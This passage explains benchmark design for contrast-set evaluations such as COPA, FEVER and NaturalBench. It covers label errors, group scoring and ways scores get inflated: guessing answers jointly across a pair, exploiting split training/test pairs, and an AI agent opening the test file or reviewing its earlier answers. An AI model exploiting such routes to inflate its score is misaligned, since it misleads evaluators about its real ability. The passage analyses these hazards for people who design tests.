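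The new items can also be less clear. In one original COPA item, a person receives a package in the mail and becomes curious. In the new version, the person receives "someone's package" and takes it to the post office, so the answer depends on one easily missed word. Kavumba and colleagues had three people answer 100 items from each set, and the majority answer was correct for all 100 original items and 97 of the balanced ones. Agreement among the three, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.97 for the original items and 0.80 for the balanced ones.

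A group score magnifies such problems because one wrong key invalidates the whole set. Two people who relabelled a sample of the new FEVER combinations agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. If the intended labels were wrong in the other 6% of cases, and the errors were independent, only 0.94⁴, or 78%, of the sets of four would be entirely correct, and a perfect model could score no higher. A solver can check the keys of a logic problem, but for ordinary text the designer needs people to answer both the original and the edited item without knowing which is which.

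### When the test-taker sees both items

The proof assumes that the test-taker answers each item without using the other item in the pair. A test-taker who sees both items and knows that their answers differ can guess both with one coin toss, and will get both right half the time instead of a quarter. In a NaturalBench set, only two patterns of answers are possible, so choosing between them by coin toss would raise the expected group score from about 6% to 50%.

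A model can also score higher when its answers to a set of items are chosen together. *NaturalBench* compared the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to its answers across the four items in a set, then made it give each answer exactly twice. Its group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. GPT-4o could often tell which photograph fitted a question better, but it leaned too far towards one answer when it judged each photograph separately. A low group score can therefore reflect a bias towards "yes" rather than an inability to see the difference. Users normally ask about one photograph at a time, so the lower score is the better guide to how the model will perform for them.

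As with rotated options, separate prompts keep the items apart, unless an AI agent can open the test file or look back at its earlier answers.

Published answer keys create a similar problem. If a designer releases half of the items for training and splits the pairs between the two halves, anyone can find a test item's partner in the training half, give the opposite answer, and score 100% without reading the question. A model that learned to repeat the partner's answer would score zero, and someone running a blind audit might then mistake a serious leak for a clean result. Kavumba and colleagues avoided this by keeping both items of a pair together when they divided their training data.
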